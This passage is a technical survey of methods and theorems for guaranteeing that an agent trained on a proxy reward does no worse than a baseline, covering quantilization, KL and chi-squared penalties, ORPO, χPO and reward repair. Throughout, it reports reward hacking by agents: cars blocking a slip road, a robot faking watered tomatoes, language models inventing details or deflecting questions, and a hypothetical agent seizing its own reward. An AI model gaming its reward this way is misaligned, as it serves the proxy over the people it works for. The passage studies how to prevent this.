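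A bound on cost is not yet a "no worse" guarantee. If the true reward is the proxy minus c, and the baseline's average hidden cost is C, then

J(agent) − J(baseline) ≥ proxy gain − (1/q − 1) · C

The table applies this to a baseline whose proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with C = 0.05.

| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Largest extra hidden cost | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
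| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.95 | −2.28 |

Stronger selection helps at first, but the possible harm grows much faster than the gain in proxy reward. To choose q, the designer needs an upper limit on C. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defends the assumption that C is small by arguing that teachers may forget some possible failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make.

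The assumption that c is never negative is harder to defend, because it means the proxy can overrate an action but never underrate one. A nurse's conversations with patients may help them in ways that a proxy based on speed doesn't measure. A quantilizer that keeps only the fastest 1% of the nurse's behaviour could lose that benefit, and the bound doesn't include that loss.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the baseline. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, which limits the increase to a factor of 10. Assuming that costs arise independently in each round also avoids the problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes the independent-cost case by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives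 a polynomial-time algorithm.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a similar system is easy to build for a language model. It draws 100 answers from the baseline and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. No answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline, so the quantilizer's bound on hidden harm also applies to this system.

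### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy, who designed the agent that delegates to a sane advisor, has also proposed the Hippocratic principle, which requires that an AI not leave things worse, in expectation and according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Kosoy's approach combines quantilizing with delegation.

Quantilization and delegation make up for each other's weaknesses. A quantilizer has to know what the user would do, and delegation provides examples. Delegation also gives the agent a safe choice when it can't guarantee an improvement. In the table, the guaranteed gain for q = 0.1 becomes negative once C exceeds about 0.195. An agent that can't rule out a C that high can hand control back to the user, which gives a gain of zero.

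The user's beliefs set the standard, so a user who is wrong about the world may approve of help that does harm.

### Correlated proxies

A quantilizer's guarantee holds however bad the proxy is. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead assume that the proxy correlates with true reward on ordinary behaviour, and use this to guarantee a gain in true reward. They study both hand-written proxies and ones learned from people's judgments.

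In one of their examples, an algorithm controls a few of the cars joining a motorway in a traffic simulator. The designer wants short journeys and uses average speed as the proxy. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, but the trained cars stop on the slip road and block it. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely and average speed rises, while the drivers stuck behind them never arrive.

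"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines reward hacking by two conditions. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and a policy optimized for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy. The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Under the second, an agent that exploits the proxy but still beats a poor baseline does not count as hacking. The definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits.

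In their main theorem, J is the average discounted reward per step and J̃ is the same average for the proxy. If the agent visits only state-action pairs that the base policy sometimes visits, then

[J(agent) − J(base)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J̃(agent) − J̃(base)] / σ̃ − √[ (1 − r²) · χ² ] }

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, so both gains are measured in standard deviations. The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain.

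With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.6 · √χ². Suppose the agent has raised the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the guaranteed true gain is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the agent moved further from the baseline for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the guarantee is (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.375, and the policy may be worse than the baseline.

To prove the theorem, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the proxy's error, which averages zero under the base policy and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy's occupancy measure to the agent's can raise the average error by at most √[(1 − r²)χ²]. Therefore

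proxy gain − r · (true gain) ≤ √[ (1 − r²) · χ² ]

and rearranging gives the theorem.

A weaker proxy lowers the largest possible guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. A policy's proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so with χ² = 1 the guarantee is at most 0.5 when r is 0.8 and 0.21 when r is 0.4.

The bound is zero for the base policy, so an agent that maximizes the bound is no worse than the base policy, as with FREEHAND. To maximize the bound, the designer subtracts a penalty of σ̃ · √(1 − r²) · √χ² from the agent's proxy return.

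The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find an improvement, even when an obvious one exists. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a family of examples. In one, two-thirds of requests are type A, and the baseline answers half of these well and half badly. The rest are type B, for which every answer is equally good.

| Case (each one-third of the total) | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
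| Type A, good answer | 1 | 1 |
| Type A, bad answer | −1 | 0 |
| Type B | 0 | −1 |

The correlation is 0.5. An agent that always answers type A well improves the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem allows for a loss of 0.60. No policy in this example has a positive bound, so a cautious designer would keep the baseline.

The bound is low because the proxy underrates type B requests. The agent can't exploit this error, since it doesn't choose its requests. The designer could subtract each request type's average reward under the base policy from both the proxy and the true reward. This would leave every policy's gain unchanged but raise the correlation to 1, so the bound would equal the true gain. The correction is valid only where the agent's actions don't affect which situations it meets.

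### Similar actions, different outcomes

Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence between the agent's and the baseline's action probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits. This penalty is easy to calculate, but small differences in action can add up to a very different outcome.

Consider a patient whose blood glucose is in the healthy range. At each step, the glucose has a 1% chance of leaving the range for good under the base policy and a 2% chance under a second policy. With γ = 0.99, the base policy keeps the patient in range for about half of the discounted time and the second policy for about a third. If each chance is the probability that the policy picks a harmful dose, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004. With chances of 0.01% and 0.02% and γ = 0.9999, the divergence drops to 0.00004, but the shares of time are still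 about a half and a third.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this structure to prove an impossibility result for every penalty that increases with an f-divergence between action probabilities, such as KL or chi-squared, however the penalty is scaled. For any such penalty and any correlation below 1, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the baseline on the penalized proxy but earns less true reward. In their construction, the proxy assigns a higher reward to the bad state, while other states, which the agent can't affect, keep the overall correlation positive.

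With a correlation of 0.8 and the 1% and 2% chances, the second policy gains 0.033 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses the same amount of true reward. A KL penalty on actions would need a weight of about 250 to exceed this gain, and about 26,000 in the slower version. The theorem's occupancy penalty is about 0.064 in both versions, which is larger than the gain.

The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model receives one prompt and writes one answer, because the model does not influence which prompt it gets. For KL, they are also the same if each word counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of words leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

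### The penalties in practice

Because occupancy measures cannot be calculated directly in a large environment, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, ORPO, uses this estimate to reduce the reward for unusual behaviour.

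They tested the penalties on the traffic task and four others. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political downsides. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a spot where all of them appear watered. In the language-model task, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

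| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent ended up far worse than the baseline in every task. The penalties differed most in the glucose task. The KL penalty on actions kept the agent from doing far worse than the baseline but gave no improvement, while the occupancy penalty came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. An agent can stay close to the base policy's doses and still give slightly too little insulin at each step, until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

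In the language-model task, KL and chi-squared typically performed similarly, but chi-squared was more reliable. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's. With chi-squared, the trained model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. With KL, the median win rate was 51.5%, but in one run the model won only 12%.

These results make all the penalties look more effective than they would be in practice, because the researchers picked the weight for each penalty that gave the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. In the glucose task, the occupancy chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at only three of the seven weights tested.

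At the largest of those weights, σ̃, the agent scored −113.3, well below the base policy. The theorem never requires a larger weight when the correlation is positive, so an exact maximizer would have done no worse than the base policy. The shortfall must therefore come from the estimated ratios or from imperfect training, neither of which the theorem covers.

### The exact worst case

The proof by Laidlaw and colleagues leaves some slack. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, remove it by finding the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

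r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The table compares the two bounds for r = 0.8 and g = 0.9.

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.375 | +0.458 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.352 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same point for a geometric reason. The proxy and the true reward can be drawn as two arrows, with a correlation of 0.8 corresponding to an angle of 37° between them. The agent's departure from the baseline is a third arrow, with length √χ². When χ² is 1, this arrow is 26° from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, 63° from the departure, so the departure still increases it. When χ² is 4, the departure is 63° from the proxy and up to 100° from the true reward, so it can reduce the true reward, as any departure more than 90° away does.

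For any policy with a positive proxy gain, both bounds are at least zero exactly when g² ≥ (1 − r²)χ². The newer bound is more accurate and can rank policies differently, but it certifies no additional policy as "no worse". Because the newer bound is the exact worst case, no method that uses only the correlation can certify more policies. A stronger guarantee requires more information about the true reward. Liu and colleagues seek one in a second version of their method, which assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

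In their experiments on the same five tasks, the main method earned more true reward than the baseline every time. In the pandemic task, it scored −11.01 against the baseline's −12.01, and the version with known features scored −9.90. But the theorem did not certify these improvements. On their scale for worst-case reward, where the baseline scores zero, the chosen policies scored between −1.37 in the tomato task and −268 in the traffic task, across the four tasks for which they list results at each setting. A designer who relied on the guarantee alone would have kept the baseline each time. The experiments are good evidence that penalizing departure works in practice, but they don't show that the bound can certify a useful policy.

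The original ORPO agents sometimes visited states and actions the baseline never reached, where the theorem doesn't apply. Training the discriminator for longer made this much less common. ORPO's protection therefore depends partly on how well the discriminator recognizes behaviour that was rare in its training data.

### Estimating the correlation

Both theorems take r as given. If the reward is learned, a small prediction error is enough to show that r is high. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation r is at least 0.8 if the learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. But measuring that error requires examples of the true reward.

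Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose r. They trained policies with nine values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which can be computed without the true reward. In the traffic task, only two of the nine values produced a policy better than the baseline. In the tomato task, the true reward was 8.24 at r = 0.4, 0.13 at r = 0.1 and 0.37 at r = 0.9, compared with 5.96 for the baseline. The failure at r = 0.1 is surprising because assuming a lower correlation should make the agent more cautious. It again suggests that training fell well short of the exact solution.

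Another suggestion is to have people judge the true reward for a sample of the baseline's behaviour, then use the lower end of a confidence interval for r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. If 100 judgments give a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 is then guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline only up to a χ² divergence of about 1.66, instead of the 2.25 allowed if r is exactly 0.8. With 1,000 judgments, the limit rises to about 2.04. This method is practical if people can judge the true reward of a single state and action, but many proxies are used because people can't do that.

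A sample can also miss rare disasters. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8 in ordinary situations, but one in a million of the baseline's actions causes a disaster with a true reward 1,000 ordinary standard deviations below average, and the proxy gives these actions an average score. The disasters double the variance of the true reward, so the correlation across all actions is only about 0.57. A sample of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of containing no disaster, so the designer will probably estimate 0.8.

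An agent might gain 0.9 on the proxy in ordinary situations but also raise the chance of disaster to one in a thousand. Its χ² can be as low as about 1.8, so with r = 0.8 the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues appears to guarantee a true gain of about 0.12. But the agent gains 0.72 from its ordinary behaviour and loses 1 from disasters, which leaves it 0.28 worse than the baseline. The theorem is still correct, because its bound is negative when calculated with the real correlation. A 0.01-quantilizer with the same baseline could raise the chance of disaster to at most one in 10,000, for an average loss of 0.1. Its limit applies to each action separately, so it holds even if nobody has ever seen the disaster or estimated a correlation.

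## Why a KL penalty does not secure the guarantee

Developers of language models usually keep a model close to the baseline by penalizing KL divergence from it. Even when the model only answers single prompts, this penalty can fail if the learned reward has extreme errors, if the reference model only approximates the people it imitates, or if the recorded comparisons don't cover some answers the model could give.

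### The objective and its solution

Let r̂(x, a) be the learned reward for answer a to prompt x. The standard objective, as Hahami and colleagues state it, is to maximize

E[ r̂(x, a) ] − β · KL(policy‖reference)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximizes it is

π(a | x) = reference(a | x) · exp(r̂(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer whose reward is higher by β becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that the objective equals a constant minus β times the policy's KL divergence from this solution, so no other policy scores as high.

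The objective resembles a baseline guarantee because the reference pays no penalty. The best policy must score at least as high as the reference, and therefore

proxy return of π − proxy return of reference ≥ β · KL(π‖reference) ≥ 0

This would prove that the agent is no worse than the reference if r̂ were the true reward, but r̂ is learned, so it proves only that r̂ goes up.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The proxy is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the other two, the formula gives these results.

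| Penalty weight β | Probability of third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A mild departure from the reference helps, because the proxy correctly scores the first answer above the second. With a weaker penalty, the agent mostly gives the worst answer. A designer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where true performance starts to decline, because the proxy score keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

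Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in language models in 2023. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the proxy reward kept rising while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true reward, first rose and then fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of using a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

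The problem persists in current experiments. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three families of models and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not reflect better true quality, as measured by two gold reward models. The rest of the gain was real, so by this measure the models still beat their starting point on average. But with one proxy, they learned to invent details about things that don't exist, and did so on 97% to 100% of test questions. With another, they deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

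### Extreme errors at almost no cost

A small KL divergence from the baseline policy does little to limit how far an agent can inflate its proxy reward if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case, for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

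To construct the policy, choose a threshold t and a number c. The agent gives answers with a proxy reward above t a total probability of c/t and leaves the rest of the probability to all other answers. Within each group, it keeps the reference's relative probabilities. The proxy gain is at least about c, since the agent collects more than t with probability c/t. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / (reference's probability of exceeding t) ]

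If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression approaches zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10 and a proxy that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference.

| Threshold t | Reference's probability | Agent's probability | Proxy gain | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
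| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 15 | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ |

If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, a proxy gain of 10 from this construction would require a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold.

A language model can carry out the construction on whole texts, because some set of word-by-word probabilities produces any desired distribution over them.

How much the agent loses depends on the true rewards of its extreme answers. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward of the agent in the first row differs from the reference's by at most 0.01, so its huge proxy gain brings almost no real benefit or harm. If those answers are disasters with a true reward of −1,000, the agent loses about 10 on average.

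The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most results looked close to a bell curve, which has a light tail, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring nonsense. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

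If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, exp(r̂/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, and the error doesn't affect how strongly the agent favours good answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Light tails without independence are not enough, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and suggest that its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall.

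One repair is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail but can introduce an error of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose capped reward would not reflect very large gains or losses. A cap also leaves milder errors in place, as in the three-answer example, where every reward is already between 0 and 1. If the error has finite variance, a limit on chi-squared divergence blocks the construction without a cap, as the last column suggests. This follows from the same inequality that supports the correlated-proxy theorem.

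### An imitated baseline

The reference model is itself trained, usually on text that people wrote. Developers want the agent to stay close to those people, but the penalty measures its distance from the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be at zero distance from the model and infinitely far from the people. Suppose people never take some action and the model gives it a probability of 1%. The model is still a good imitation, since the people's KL divergence from it is only about 0.01. An agent that copies the model incurs no penalty, but it takes that action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

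A good imitator has to assign some probability to such actions, because it can't be sure what people would do in a new situation. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how much an agent can gain from this uncertainty. They assume an ideal Bayesian imitator with the usual prior over programs, which favours shorter ones.

1. Pick an event E that has never happened, and any program that predicts the demonstrator.
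2. Write a second program that behaves like the first until E happens and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers a description of E, the reward and a search for the policy.
4. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no data can change their relative weight. The imitator still gives the second at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

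After E, the agent can follow the reward-maximizing policy with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, whether it acts for a thousand more steps or a billion. If Δ is 50, the total is about 35 nats, the unit used here. The same construction protects Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent from unprecedented events, but here it helps the agent get around the penalty.

More demonstrations barely help, because as they accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator, and the policy it describes is harmful only if nearly maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, for example if an agent could get that much reward only by taking control of its own reward.

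One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy for the teacher. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which was 256 tokens (word pieces) long, instead of a KL penalty.

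With a KL budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the reward model scored each empty reply as a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. Another language model compared transcripts and picked the original Mixtral teacher over this agent 88.7% of the time. With a budget of 10, the figure was 84.7%.

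A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that its reference model does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent probably diverged from human behavior by more than its budget. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent. A small average divergence per word therefore gives little assurance of safety in a long conversation.

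The silent policy was simple, as the theorem predicts, but its simplicity did not come from maximizing reward, so the experiment supports only part of the argument. It does show directly that a tight KL limit can leave an agent much worse than its baseline.

Cohen and colleagues fix this by replacing the reference policy with the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true model stays plausible, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Under such a limit, the policy cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

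This approach requires the agent to sometimes ask for help, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of it. Even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator as the baseline, the KL penalty would still have its other weaknesses. For example, with a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent could do something in every conversation that a person does in only one of 22,000.

### Answers missing from the comparisons

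A penalty for departing from the reference policy should be large where the data give little information about the reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty is too small there. In the paper's example, the learner has n comparisons between answers drawn from the reference policy. One safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of one half. Two rare answers have a probability of 1/(2n) each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which. All remaining answers are worth 0.

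With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess which one is good. The table shows the result of a wrong guess under the ordinary KL penalty and under Huang and colleagues' alternative, which adds a chi-squared penalty of the same weight. The reference earns 0.25.

| Weight β | KL: probability of worthless rare answer | KL: true return | KL and chi-squared: probability | KL and chi-squared: true return |
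|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. Under the mixed penalty, it can grow by a factor of only about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 500 million and 21. The KL penalty does well in this example at a weight of 0.1, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no weight works well.

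A new method, χPO, builds the mixed penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method. DPO rearranges the closed-form solution so that β · log(π/reference) serves as the reward, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO also degrades at higher KL budgets, even though DPO never trains a separate reward model. χPO changes one line of DPO's code, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the probability ratio π/reference.

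Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and with high probability,

J(target) − J(agent) ≤ V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

when β suits the target. Here C is one plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V limits the range of rewards that those policies imply. If the target is the reference itself, C is 1, so the possible shortfall against the baseline shrinks like 1/√n.

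The factor e^(2R) makes the number of comparisons needed grow rapidly with R. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and V = 2R, a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum reward takes about 370,000 comparisons when R is 1 and 3 trillion when R is 5, leaving out constants. FREEHAND's guarantee against the reference has no such factor, but it requires a difficult search for the worst reward. The χPO theorem also assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that a suitable policy is among the candidates, and that the designer sets β well without being able to calculate its best value. Huang and colleagues prove that if no reward fits people's preferences, good coverage of the target alone is not enough for any comparable guarantee.

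In a test on summarizing online posts, χPO and DPO performed similarly at the usual settings, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8% against a fixed baseline. After four passes through the data instead of one, the rates were 48% for χPO and 38% for DPO. With four passes and a penalty ten times weaker, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The chi-squared term greatly reduced the drop in performance from poor settings, although χPO's win rate still fell below 50% in one case.

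### Repairing the proxy

Another approach is to collect comparisons in the states the agent visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces preference-based reward repair (PBRR), which starts by training an agent on a hand-written proxy reward. People compare the agent's runs with the reference policy's runs, and PBRR uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process. PBRR is designed to leave the proxy unchanged on pairs it already ranks correctly and, when a ranking is wrong, to favor lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's.

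If the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is provably no worse than the reference. The proof assumes that people judge a run by its regret, meaning how much its actions lose compared with optimal ones. If the agent were worse than the reference, some run of the agent would have more regret than some run of the reference, and people would prefer the reference's run. The repaired reward must also rank that run higher. But the agent is optimal under the repaired reward, so its runs have no regret under that reward and no other run can rank higher, which is a contradiction.

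The theorem assumes noiseless judgments comparing every possible pair of runs, a repaired reward that fits all of those judgments, and an exactly optimal agent. It doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the assumption about regret strong for their own experiments, which used noisy simulated judgments based on total reward.

In those experiments, PBRR beat the reference policy on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, and it usually needed fewer comparisons than other methods. It even worked with a random reference policy, which gives people something to compare with but is a very low standard. In the glucose task, training longer on the final repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

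New comparisons are therefore needed throughout training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a proxy trained to predict an expert model's scores. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but the agent over-optimized the new version within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust. Any such method also has to let the agent act on a faulty reward before people can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not where mistakes are permanent.

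### When the ranking is right

The ordinary KL objective does guarantee improvement if the learned reward ranks all actions correctly, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy maximizing this objective then earns more true reward than the reference for every positive β, provided that the reference gives every action some probability and the actions are not all equally good.

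To see why, let w(a) be the agent's probability of action a divided by the reference's. The average of w under the reference is 1, so

J(agent) − J(reference) = covariance of w and the true reward under the reference

In the closed-form solution, w is proportional to exp(r̂/β), so it rises with the learned reward. If the learned reward's ordering is correct, w also rises with the true reward, so their covariance is positive.

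By the same identity, the optimal policy for a given β is no worse than the reference if and only if exp(r̂/β) and the true reward have nonnegative covariance. When β is large, this is nearly the same as requiring a positive correlation between r̂ and the true reward. When β is small, the exponential weights the highest-scoring answers very heavily, so a few rare errors can determine whether the condition holds.

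A correct order over all actions is therefore a very strong condition. In the three-answer example, the proxy would correctly rank 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference. With β = 0.02, the agent still did far worse than the reference, because both of the proxy's mistakes involved the answer it rated highest. A language model can give an enormous number of answers to each prompt, and the theorem requires the right order for every pair.

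Nishimori and colleagues show that a suitable training loss can recover this order even if raters make random mistakes, as long as each kind of mistake happens less than half the time. But the proof requires unlimited data covering every pair and an error rate that doesn't depend on which answers the rater is comparing. Raters who consistently favor longer answers violate that last assumption.

Developers mostly evaluate reward models by the share of response pairs they rank correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that this measure treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and proposes measures that account for the harm each mistake does. These usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with that performance was sometimes weak.

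## Testing the claim with data and human judges

Most of the guarantees so far depend on how the agent learned, and they fail if the learning method's assumptions are false. A designer can instead ignore the training and test whether the finished policy is no worse than the baseline. This test works for any policy, but it needs evidence that wasn't used in training.

### Holding back data for a test

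Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe such a test for recorded runs with known rewards:

1. Put a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least the baseline's return. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

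A candidate worse than the baseline passes only if the bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. The candidate can come from any learning method, whereas SPIBB gets its guarantee by restricting how the policy may change.

The split is necessary because a search over many policies will usually find one that looks good by luck. If a designer tested 20 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

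Repeating the whole procedure also raises the risk of accepting a bad policy. The original paper put the chance of ever doing so at no more than 2δ over any number of rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 0.05, the risk over ten rounds could be up to 50%. A designer who wants to keep it to 5% can set δ to 0.005 in each round. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule repeatedly, and each policy it adopts becomes the standard for the next, so one wrong acceptance also lowers the standard for later rounds.

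Step 3 has to estimate the candidate's return without running it. Like the exploration method of Daoudi and colleagues, it weights each recorded run by how many times more likely the candidate was to produce it than the baseline:

weighted return = return · Πₜ [ candidate(aₜ | sₜ) / baseline(aₜ | sₜ) ]

On average, the weighted return equals the candidate's true return. The designer needs no model of the environment but must know the baseline's action probabilities. The environment must also stay the same after the test. If returns are never negative, the estimate is too low when the candidate takes actions that the baseline never takes. Poor coverage therefore makes the test reject good policies but does not make it accept bad ones.

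Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on a small grid, a standard car-control task and an advertising problem built from a company's data. In the car task, the procedure needed 900 runs to find an improvement using a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. With an approximate bound, which resamples the data to estimate its error, it needed as few as 50. With δ at 0.05, the share of wrongly accepted policies was below 0.6% in the car task and zero in the other two.

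### Reweighting over long horizons

Small differences between two policies multiply over a long run. Suppose the baseline picks between two actions with a fair coin toss at every step, and the candidate takes the first with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The weight's average stays at 1, but its variance after T steps is 1.04ᵀ − 1. This is also the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' runs.

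The table shows how many runs are needed for a standard error of 0.05 if every run has a return of exactly 1. The returns then have no variance, so all the uncertainty comes from the weights.

| Steps | Variance of the weight | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 480 |
| 100 | 50 | 20,000 |
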